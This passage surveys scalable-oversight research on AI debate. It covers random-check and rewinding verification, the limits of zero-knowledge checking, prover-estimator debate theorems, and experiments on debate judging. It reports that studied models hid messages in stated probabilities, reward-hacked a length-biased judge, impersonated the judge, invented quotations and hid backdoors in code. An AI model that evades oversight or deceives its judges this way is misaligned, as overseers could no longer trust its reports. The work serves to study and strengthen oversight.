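This works if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. A false conclusion then requires more than a fraction ε of the answers to be wrong, and 2/ε random checks will probably find one. If the million-question contract review can tolerate 1% wrong answers, the judge makes 200 checks. The chance of missing every wrong answer is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and 1,000 checks reduce it to about 0.004%. These numbers would be the same for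 a contract a thousand times longer.

Because this method relies on cryptography, its guarantee holds only against cheaters with polynomial compute. Another version by Chen and colleagues withstands unlimited compute and needs roughly d/ε queries, where d is the number of layers of questions that depend on earlier answers. They also show that one query is enough, without any robustness, if the source of answers is a low-degree polynomial. A database can take this form, but human judgement has no obvious structure like this.

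No single-prover method can keep the judge's work small for every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), which relies on computations whose result depends on every answer. For example, a procedure might collect answers to a million unpredictable yes-or-no questions and output whether the number of yeses is even. One false answer would reverse the result. Random checks would almost certainly miss it, but an honest opponent in a debate could point to it.

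Many contract questions are like this case, such as whether any clause permits early termination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose contracts as an example partly because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps with scattered human mistakes, but a dishonest prover can choose where to cheat. If five people judge each of a million clauses, the prover can hide one bad clause by altering three of the five million answers. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough.

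The prover also has to carry out the whole computation and prove that it did. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the work the proof requires by giving the judge control over the machine that runs the prover. The judge saves the prover's state, asks about one part of the record, restores the saved state and asks about another part. The prover does not remember the first question, so it cannot adapt its second answer to it. The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the computation, and the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited compute. The guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that the judge does not reset.

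Guan and colleagues tested this on a task similar to the digit experiment from 2018. A program guessed a digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over up to 67 million such guesses about one image. The judge typically checked about 76 guesses, whatever the total, and had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. At the largest size, checking took 12% as long as running the computation, not counting a one-time preparation step. Below about seven million guesses, checking took longer than running the computation.

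The honest prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation at the largest sizes. A majority vote is also a favourable test, because its result usually changes only if many guesses change.

### What the honest side has to reveal

All these methods can expose information that the honest party would rather keep private. A company may want to prove that a new drug molecule passes certain laboratory tests without revealing its structure, which is a trade secret. An employer may need to know that someone is fit to work at heights, but has no right to see the person's medical records. If winning requires revealing such information, an honest party may prefer not to take part.

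Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study whether such checks could be zero-knowledge, meaning that the judge learns nothing except that the claim is true. They prove that no method can achieve this for every computation that relies on outside answers, even if the judge is allowed to work much longer than the computation takes.

The proof uses an artificial case that resembles the drug example. Suppose there are 40 tests and about a trillion possible molecules, and every test result is random. A company claims to have a molecule that passes all 40. Each molecule has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing them all, so there is a 37% chance that none does. If none does, a dishonest company can pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passes, and otherwise behave exactly as an honest company would.

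A customer who never tests that molecule sees the same messages and laboratory results as they would if the claim were true. To catch the lie, the customer has to test that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. The customer cannot tell in advance which company is honest, so the honest company has to reveal its molecule too.

The proof also rules out a weaker form of privacy, in which the customer may learn something about the molecule but not enough to reconstruct it. Private checks may still be possible for some tasks, since real test results follow patterns that random ones lack.

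Adding a second debater does not solve the problem. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can send it to the judge. If only the debater making the claim knows it, the opponent and judge together are in the customer's position, so the same proof applies.

Chiesa and colleagues propose that whoever supplies the outside answers should sign them digitally. The laboratory signs each test result, and the company uses standard cryptography to prove that it holds signed results showing that its molecule passed. The customer can check the proof quickly without contacting the laboratory or learning the structure. This approach does not require an honest opponent or a robust conclusion. But the customer has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and protect its signing key, and the laboratory still sees the molecule.

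Debaters can also slip in information that the judge did not ask for. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which the winning debater also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. In their mathematical version, which uses the 2023 protocol for judges who disagree, the debater encodes the hidden message by shifting each stated probability slightly up or down.

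With the constants from the 2023 proof and K = 1, a shift just under 1/2,400 is normally too small for an honest opponent to challenge. It changes the debater's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. But the information revealed grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift, so a shift of this size could reveal much of the message after several million steps.

Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent also challenge a run of steps whose errors lean in the same direction. Under their theorem, catching a shift of 1/2,400 requires auditing about 256 steps instead of one. The debaters do no more work per step, so the judge does the extra work.

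## Penalising arguments that depend on every step

Doubly-efficient debate protects an honest debater from obfuscated arguments, but both debaters must be able to carry out the whole procedure, which may be infeasible if it has a trillion steps. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursion with prover-estimator debate, which gives the opponent an easier task. The opponent only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find a false one.

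The prover makes the argument, and the estimator assigns a probability to each subclaim. Either may be the honest party. The prover chooses which subclaim to debate next and gets a reward for showing that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover cannot tell which way the probabilities are wrong and gets almost no reward.

### One debate, round by round

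Suppose the prover claims that a software update is safe. It supports the claim with three subclaims, each about a different set of tests, and the claim holds if at least two of the subclaims are true. The debaters split claims this way for three rounds before the judge checks anything.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the protocol in July 2026 to correct an error in its main theorem. In the revised version, the prover first answers yes or no, and the estimator estimates the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol then draws yes or no at random, using that probability for yes, and the prover receives a small reward if the draw matches its answer. If the estimate is 70%, a prover that answered yes has a 70% chance of this reward.

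Each round then has four steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw turns these into true-or-false answers, which together give a verdict on the current claim.
4. The prover wins or loses its bet on the verdict, then picks one subclaim for the next round.

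When the estimator has given the claim 70% and the prover has called that too low, the prover gains 0.3 times the round's stake if the verdict is "true" and loses 0.7 times the stake if it is "false". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If the new subclaim probabilities also imply 70%, the prover breaks even on average. If they imply 100%, it gains 0.3 times the stake. The bet therefore tests whether the estimator is consistent from one round to the next. After the last round, the judge answers the one remaining question, and the final bet compares the estimator's probability with that answer.

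The stakes grow as the debate goes on. In this example, the reward at the start is 0.198, and the stakes are 0.296, 0.444 and 0.667 in the three rounds and 1 for the judge's check. Each value is 1.5 times the one before.

The growth stops a dishonest estimator from hiding a large lie in many small ones. Suppose the update is safe and all the subclaims are true, but the estimator gives the claim only 70%. If it then tells the truth about the subclaims, it contradicts itself and loses 0.3 × 0.296, or 0.089. To stay consistent, it has to report a 30% chance that at least two subclaims are false. It loses least by giving each of the three pairs a 10% chance of being false together. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so the estimator gives it an 80% chance of being true.

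The estimator's error has now shrunk from 30 percentage points to 20, but the next stake is 1.5 times as high. If the estimator keeps going, its error falls to 13.3 points and then to 8.9. The judge then finds that the last subclaim is true, and the estimator loses 0.089, as much as it would have lost by telling the truth in the first round. Lying at the start reduced its loss by only 0.3 × 0.198, or 0.059, so it would have done better to be honest.

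### How an estimator can win without finding the flaw

Now suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Both debaters know that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither knows which. In ordinary recursive debate, an honest opponent would have to guess which one, and would be right 10% of the time.

An honest estimator gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true and each subclaim a 90% chance. These numbers are consistent because the estimator can also specify that exactly one subclaim is false. The prover gets nothing from the opening draw, so it can gain only by betting on a subclaim. If it bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 times the stake nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 times the stake one time in ten, which averages zero. Betting that 90% is too high also averages zero.

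If the prover repeats the trick for three rounds, there is one false statement among 1,000, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. The judge will almost certainly find the last statement true. In ordinary recursive debate, the liar would then win. Here the prover gains only 0.001, because the estimator had already rated the statement as probably true. The same strategy works against the factoring trick, since the estimator can give each range a fair probability without finding any factors.

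Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer often cannot find the bug in a long piece of code, but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. Similarly, nobody can make money by betting against a weather forecast if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain and nobody can tell in advance which of those days will be rainy.

The proof extends this idea to every possible prover. It starts with arbitrary probabilities and looks for a bet that would earn the prover a profit. It adjusts the probabilities to remove that profit, then looks for another bet. After a limited number of adjustments, no bet available to the prover earns more than a small amount on average. The resulting estimator is fairly small because it only runs the prover repeatedly and applies the adjustments.

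However, nobody can build an estimator this way in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that each adjustment requires the true answers, which may take exponential compute to find. The proof shows that an efficient estimator exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds it.

### What the 2026 revision corrected

The correction replaces conditional probabilities with marginal ones. In the example, each of the ten subclaims considered alone has a 90% chance of being true, which is its marginal probability. But the protocol draws the answers in order. If the first nine come out true, the tenth has to be false, so its conditional probability of being true is 0%.

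The 2025 protocol carried the conditional probability into the next round. A dishonest prover could therefore wait for a draw in which the first nine subclaims came out true, choose the tenth, and bet that its conditional probability of 0% was too low. The draw contains no information about which subclaim is actually false, so a judge who checked the tenth would still find it true 90% of the time. The estimator would lose heavily even though its probabilities were fair. Carrying the marginal probability forward instead prevents this.

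The 2025 definition of stability also used conditional probabilities, which made arguments look more stable than they were. If three subclaims each have an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least two are false is only 2.8%. But a dishonest estimator can correlate its errors. If it gives each pair a 5% chance of being false together, every subclaim stays at 10%, but the chance that the claim fails rises to 15%.

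The 2025 theorem assumed that an error in the subclaims would shrink by at least half by the time it reached the main claim. This cannot happen with marginal probabilities, because the estimator can always arrange for just enough subclaims to fail together. An error of 10% in each subclaim can then produce an error of at least 10% in any claim that depends on them. The revised theorem therefore allows errors to grow but includes a penalty for that growth.

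### Three arguments and their stability

A step in an argument has stability ρ (rho) if errors of at most ε in the marginal probability of each subclaim change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. ρ therefore limits how much errors can grow in one step, and a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Researchers who combine the results of many studies often apply a similar test, dropping one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

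In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim holds if most published studies on a subject support it. Suppose 40 of 60 do. At least ten of those 40 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each has a probability ε of being wrong, the expected number of wrong ones is 40ε, so the chance of ten or more is at most 40ε/10, or 4ε. A two-thirds majority therefore has ρ = 4, and a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the claim.

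If 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a mistake in any one of those 50 reverses the result. An estimator can give each of the 50 a 1% chance of being wrong and specify that no two are wrong together. The claim then has a 50% chance of failing, so ρ = 50.

When an argument needs all q of its steps, ρ = q. A 1% doubt about each of 99 steps can add up to a 99% doubt about the conclusion. Most mathematical proofs depend on every step, and so does the argument that no clause in a contract permits early termination.

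The growth compounds over rounds. If ρ = 4 at every step, three rounds can turn a 1% error in the smallest subclaims into a 64% error in the main claim. An argument that needs every step at every level has ρ^d = q^d after d rounds, which is the number of statements at the bottom of the tree. For such an argument, accounting for stability saves nothing over checking everything.

### How much compute the estimator needs

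The theorem in the revised paper has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If every step of an honest prover's argument has stability ρ or better, and the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it raises, its expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). This holds even if the estimator has unlimited compute.
- **Soundness.** For any prover, some estimator can keep its average reward below a/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here a is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin of error. The size of the estimator is of order q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits.

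Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the honest side's compute "comparable" to its opponent's. The software example, with q = 3, ρ = 1.5 and d = 3, illustrates what this can mean. An honest prover is guaranteed an expected reward of 1/1.5⁴, or 0.198. The margin η has to be much smaller than that, or it would hide the difference between honest and dishonest provers' rewards. If η is a tenth of the reward, a prover who is right on 70% of questions can earn at most 0.158.

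The factors in the estimator's cost are then:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| q·2^(3q) | 1,536 |
| d² | 9 |
| 1/η² | about 2,563 |
| Product | about 35 million |

Multiplying this by n gives a bound of 35 billion operations for a question of 1,000 bits, and each operation may include a run of the prover. The tree has only 27 statements at the bottom, so checking them all would take far less computation.

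The bound omits an unknown constant and may be much higher than what a trained estimator would need, but its growth is still informative. Increasing the subclaims per step from three to ten raises the factor q·2^(3q) from 1,536 to about 11 billion, so the method is realistic only for arguments with a few subclaims at each step. In this example, each extra round multiplies 1/η² by ρ², or 2.25, and triples the number of statements at the bottom. If the question stays at 1,000 bits and the unknown constant is 1, the bound falls below that number only after about 100 rounds, when there are more than 10⁴⁸ statements.

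The important improvement is that the bound does not depend on how hard the flaw is to find. Even if finding a false subclaim would take a trillion times the prover's compute, the estimator needs no more compute than if finding it would take twice the prover's. "Comparable" therefore means that the honest estimator's compute is a multiple of the prover's, possibly an enormous one, that a dishonest prover cannot raise by choosing harder subclaims.

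The prover's average reward also helps developers judge how far to trust it. In the software example, if the estimator is as good as the theorem requires and the prover averages at least 0.19, the prover must be right on at least 86% of questions. An honest prover with unstable arguments can also score badly, so a lower reward does not show that the prover is lying.

The guarantee has two other weaknesses. It applies on average over many questions, so the prover may still get away with a wrong answer on some of them. It also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best response. The right estimator depends on the prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. If the estimator falls behind during training, the prover may learn to exploit it.

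### Letting the opponent reject or sample

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that avoids both weaknesses. A debater splits its claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. These answers must imply the claim under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote. If the opponent shows that the step has a higher ρ than the protocol allows, the debater loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues from there until it reaches a subclaim the judge can check.

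The opponent does not have to know which subclaims are false, or even estimate how likely each is to be false. Of the 60 studies, the debater has marked 40 as supporting the claim. If the claim is false, at least ten of those answers must be wrong, so an opponent who picks one of the 40 at random has at least a one-in-four chance, or 1/ρ, of finding a wrong one.

Some subclaims matter more than others, and the opponent should pick those more often. Suppose the claim about the studies also requires a data set to be genuine. The conclusion can then be wrong only if the data set is fake or at least ten of the 40 studies are wrong. The opponent gives the data set a weight of 1 and each study a weight of 1/10, so that every combination of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The weights add up to 5, which is the ρ of this step. The opponent then checks the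 data set a fifth of the time and each study a fiftieth of the time. If the conclusion is wrong, the opponent again has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim.

If the opponent picked evenly among the 41 subclaims, it would check the data set only 2.4% of the time. Being able to weight its choice is an advantage over the evenly spread random checks that Chen and colleagues used with a single prover. In general, the opponent finds the best weights by solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The solution is obvious for a majority vote, but a complicated rule may need a constraint for each of up to 2^q combinations of errors.

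Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. To catch it reliably, the debaters have to repeat the debate a number of times of order ρ^d, with an extra factor of log n if the chance of failure must become very small as questions get longer. For three rounds with 99 subclaims per step, the costs compare as follows:

| What the conclusion needs | ρ | ρ³ | Full search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
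| A two-thirds majority | about 4 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 50 of 99 subclaims | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| All 99 subclaims | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |

With ρ = 4, one debate catches a false claim at least 1 time in 64. Running it 64 times raises the chance to about 63%, and 293 runs raise it to 99%. Over those 293 runs, the judge answers at most 293 questions, compared with 970,299 for a full search.

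An honest debater does much more work than its opponent, because it has to answer 99 subclaims correctly in each round. Three rounds take 297 answers, and 293 debates take about 87,000 if the debater cannot reuse any answers, which is still less than a tenth of the full search. A dishonest debater has to write out as many subclaims, while its honest opponent only checks the structure of the argument and makes three random choices per debate. Repeating the debate therefore adds work for the dishonest side as well as the honest side.

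Honesty is also a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. An honest opponent can follow the same instructions against every debater, without first learning how each one behaves. The guarantee holds for each question, so a dishonest debater cannot lie only on a few important questions and rely on a good average. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training.

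Under these rules, with a limit of ρ = 4, a liar using the factoring trick loses in the first round, because the claim that a number has no factor in any of 99 ranges depends on all 99 subclaims. But an honest debater whose proof depends on all 99 of its steps would lose in the same way.

### Why better rules cannot reduce this cost

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can check the same arguments with fewer questions, as long as the only way to learn what people would judge is to ask them. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method needs on the order of ρ^d answers to check it.

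The proof favours the honest side by letting the opponent and judge work together, see the whole tree of subclaims, and choose each question after seeing the previous answers. If they ask m questions about a true argument, there is always a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if changed, and they have at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of them. Changing those answers makes the claim false, but the opponent and judge see exactly what they saw before unless they ask about one of them. With ρ^d = 64, asking 16 questions gives them at most a 25% chance of noticing the change. They need at least 63 questions to be right 99% of the time both when the claim is true and when it is false.

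The lower bound counts both the judge's answers and those an honest opponent works out by predicting the judge. Doubly-efficient debate therefore doesn't contradict it, even though the judge answers at most one question, because the honest opponent may have to predict all q^d answers.

The bound assumes that every question at the bottom of the tree is different and that one answer reveals nothing about another. Real questions often overlap, and a person who misreads one clause of a contract may misread similar ones. Li and colleagues conclude that improving on their protocol requires giving up the black-box model of human judgement. In the theory of interactive proofs, a verifier can do far more when it can use the internal structure of a computation. Li and colleagues doubt that the same methods would work for human judgement, because this would essentially require access to the code that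 a person's judgement runs on. They also raise the possibility of exploiting the opponent's own ability to solve the problems, which their protocol hardly uses.

### True arguments that still lose

An honest prover has a correct 100-step proof that takes one round to split up. If the stakes are set for ρ = 1.5, the reward at the start is 0.444. A dishonest estimator says that the conclusion is certainly false and gives each step a 99% chance of being correct. The prover gets nothing from the opening draw. It knows that every step is correct, but can gain only 0.01 by proving this to the judge, so the estimator loses almost nothing by telling a large lie.

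Setting the stakes for ρ = 100 would make honesty the estimator's best strategy again, but it would lower the prover's guaranteed reward to 1/10,000. The margin η would have to be smaller still, and the computation the estimator needs grows with 1/η². In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a limit of ρ = 100 would allow the argument but would require about as many debates as there are steps.

Barnes made this objection in a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the original examples, because it still rejects honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. Barnes also called the paper's title "a bit misleading".

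Barnes wanted a protocol that could distinguish between arguments like the two in the factoring example. The honest side's proof that the test for composite numbers works is long, and every step matters. But mathematicians understand the subject well enough to tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so they would know where to look for an error. Nobody would know where to look in the dishonest side's ranges of possible factors. A protocol that made this distinction could accept the proof and reject the ranges. The stability condition treats both alike because it measures only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims.

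Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues emphasise that they need stability only for usefulness, not for safety. If a prover makes an unstable argument for a false claim, an honest estimator can still keep the prover's reward low. But the protocol may fail to confirm true claims. A developer who can wait or find another argument can accept that failure. It is more serious if the true claim is a warning that a system is unsafe and the only argument for it depends on every step.

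The 2025 version offered a way to turn unstable arguments into stable ones. For every judgement in the argument, the prover would supply several independent pieces of evidence, and the majority would decide. Safety then also depends on the assumption that the evidence really is independent. If three studies all rely on the same faulty data set, a majority of them may support a false claim. The protocol cannot detect this shared reliance, so the judge has to know about it from some other source.

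Voting also helps less under the corrected definition. Suppose an argument depends on all of its ten subclaims, and a majority of three pieces of evidence decides each one. A dishonest estimator can make two pieces fail together, so the argument has ρ = 15 when measured over all 30 pieces of evidence, compared with 10 without voting. Extra evidence can make individual judgements more accurate, but the argument still depends on all ten subclaims.

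It is unclear how often good arguments avoid depending on every step. Jacob Pfau, another commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, proposed a way to test this. The debaters have read a textbook's proof of theorem X and have to convince a judge who hasn't seen it that the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present a different correct proof. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau could not say what would count as independent evidence in that case.

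Barnes also pointed out that stability can be traded against length. A short argument may be acceptable even if it is sensitive to errors, because the debaters can search it quickly. The criterion is how quickly exploring the argument reveals who is lying. Li and colleagues later quantified this trade-off by showing that each debate has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing a false claim. One round with ρ = 50 therefore needs fewer repetitions than three rounds with ρ = 4.

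Honest provers must also be able to answer every subclaim they raise. Irving explained in the discussion that without this rule, a prover could satisfy the stability condition with a mathematical trick, by rewriting a problem in an algebraic form that contains a great deal of redundant evidence. The argument would then formally be very stable, but the prover might be unable to compute the evidence.

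### What the two sides must know

Prover-estimator debate also assumes that the estimator can know whatever the prover knows. A commenter asked what would happen if only the prover knew where the flaw was. In the example with ten subclaims, a prover that knows the seventh is false can pick any other and bet that 90% is too low, gaining 0.1 times the stake every time. It can gain more by raising subclaims on subjects the estimator knows little about.

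Irving replied that the theory gives the prover and the estimator the same set of heuristics. In practice they could be copies of the same model, or similar models, with the estimator able to see the prover's context or internal reasoning. Irving thought that the prover should then be unable to hide things from the estimator. This no longer holds if the prover is a stronger or very different model, which may be able to steer the debate towards subclaims that the estimator cannot assess. The theorem relies on the same assumption when it builds the estimator from repeated runs of the prover.

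The protocol of Li and colleagues depends less on shared knowledge, because the opponent only needs to understand the structure of the argument. Even if a debater knows exactly which of its answers are false, an opponent who samples at random still finds a false one at the guaranteed rate, because the debater has to commit to all its answers before the opponent chooses.

Neither protocol protects against a judge who is wrong in a predictable way. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagined judges who always rate unpleasant claims as improbable. An honest estimator could predict and match these ratings, but the ratings might contradict each other from one round to the next. A prover could then word its subclaims to bring out the contradictions. The estimator would lose rewards either for disagreeing with the judge or for disagreeing with its own earlier probabilities.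 Irving called systematic bias a big issue and thought better protocols might withstand some kinds of it.

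## What debate experiments show about the cost of honesty

Theorems about debate describe how much work an honest debater has to do in the worst case, while experiments can show how much it has to do against the arguments AI systems actually produce. But most experiments give both debaters the same model, the same number of turns and the same word limit, so they can't show what happens when one side has to use more resources than the other.

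The usual measure is judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the right answer. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines it for debates between two identical copies of a debater. If one copy defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, a judge accuracy of 60% means that the honest debater wins 60% of the time with the same resources as its opponent. It doesn't measure how much that win rate would change if the honest debater had twice the resources.

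### Debates on equal terms

The first successful experiments after 2020 gave the debaters evidence that the judge lacked. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had debaters argue about a text the judge could not see. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges did better with debate, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of their errors under consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recounts that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

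Khan and colleagues obtained positive results with AI debaters in 2024, again using a text hidden from the judges. An honest debater in this setting can often win by pointing to the right passage, which takes much less work than searching a long argument for a flaw. The advantage shrank when judges could see everything the debaters saw. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, with mixed results. They tested only existing models, without training them to debate.

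Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. Their judge was also harder to fool than the AI judge in an earlier comparison. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael explained that the earlier judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it might have otherwise.

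*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, is the largest recent comparison of human and AI judges. They wrote 100 questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, each with one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns each of at most 100 words. They analysed 507 decisions by human non-experts and more than 75,000 by AI models. About half the people started with a false belief about the general topic.

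| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's votes after a debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

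The title overstates the contrast. Most of the AI judges were right far more often than the people before and after the debate, so they had less room to improve. When Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a general belief that was false half the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did not benefit. So some weaker AI models correct their judgements through debate, though by less than the 16 points that people gained.

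When both debaters had equivalent models and the same number of words and turns, the honest debater persuaded 57.6% of the people. The experiment never varied either side's budget, so it doesn't show how that percentage would change if one side had more than the other.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support for the hope that lying is harder. Its experiments recorded models' beliefs about subjective questions before the debates, and the models argued more persuasively for positions they held. But these questions have no known right answer, and a less persuasive argument may still take less effort to make.

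### When the two sides are unequal

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They used Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent at a game should win about ten times out of eleven. They took models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena and measured how those translated into skill at four oversight games.

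In the debate game, judges with higher general ratings performed better, while the debaters' success at misleading them stayed roughly constant. At a general rating gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7%, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% in the other three games. This gap is between the judge and the debaters, so the result doesn't show how an honest debater would fare against a dishonest one that is stronger or has more resources.

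A game about backdoors comes closer to that contest. One model hides malicious behaviour in a program, and another inspects the code for it. The hiding side gained more from general ability than the inspecting side, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked and passed the program's tests. Among backdoors that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection. Engels and colleagues did not convert ability into compute, so their results do not show how much compute one side needs relative to the other.

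Arcadia Alignment, a research group, varied the two sides' effort separately in a 2026 study of debates over programming, logic puzzles and formal proofs. A proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. For each question, the team generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. It could then give the proposer the best of ten solutions (the one most likely to win) while giving the critic only one attempt, or the other way round.

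Adding a critic usually made the chosen solution more likely to be correct, but letting the critic pick the best of ten critiques made almost no further difference. This does not settle whether honesty needs a larger budget, because the critic is the honest party only when the solution is wrong. When the solution is right, having more critiques to choose from helps a dishonest critic, so averaging over both cases can hide a benefit to honesty. The experiment also did not test a proposer that constructs arguments to hide a flaw, since its proposer chose among ordinary attempts to solve the problem. Sampling noise grew with the number of critiques, so the experiment could not rule out a small benefit.

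One of the study's limitations is that Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. A critic would start listing flaws before it had found any, withdraw several of them, and only then reach a real error. By then the judge was suspicious of everything it said. To stay credible, an honest critic needed compute to search for errors in private before it spoke.

The team also checked whether debate helped only because it used more text, by letting the proposer work alone with a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and logic puzzles, but extra thinking was the better use of compute on formal proofs.

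### Cheap text and stubborn judges

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. In early runs, the critic had no word limit, and its critiques grew much longer. It won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. Many of the solutions it defeated must have been correct, so a dishonest critic could win easily by writing more.

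Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also restricted honest critics, who sometimes needed more space to explain a subtle error. A word limit reduces the cost ratio if lies depend on length more than true objections do, but it can also make some true objections impossible to express.

With the limit in place, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the model trained against the judge without a critic. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it fell as the model learned to fool the judge. One of the model's tricks was to impersonate the judge, which it did in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete.

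This stability took more training. The team cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Both roles shared one model, so the extra training needed for the honest side can't be measured separately.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, most of the difficulty of honesty lay in convincing the judge of the truth rather than recognising it. The team trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when its task was to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

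Weakening the judge emboldened the critic, which invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Letting the proposer rebut the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. But the proposer also became more aggressive, using capital letters and making accusations, so the rebuttal improved accuracy without making the debate more honest.

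Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found no such benefit from rebuttals. They tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems without training them to debate. Debate improved the judge's score in three pairs, by 14 to 16 points in their main tests, and nearly all the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two.

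The groups differed in whether the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and in whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges verified much less once a critic was present and treated its opinion as testimony. These differences plausibly explain the results, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, so no debater was assigned to deceive. One critique may be enough to correct an honest mistake but not to counter an opponent trained to win.

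### A first attempt at prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate, in which one side splits a claim into subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities. They used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test whose passages often run to several thousand words. The prover and estimator began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge, and a majority of several checks decided each final subclaim.

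The estimator trained after every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, and perfect predictions give 0. The prover trained after every fifth batch. It was rewarded for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct answers, and penalized for moving far from the original model.

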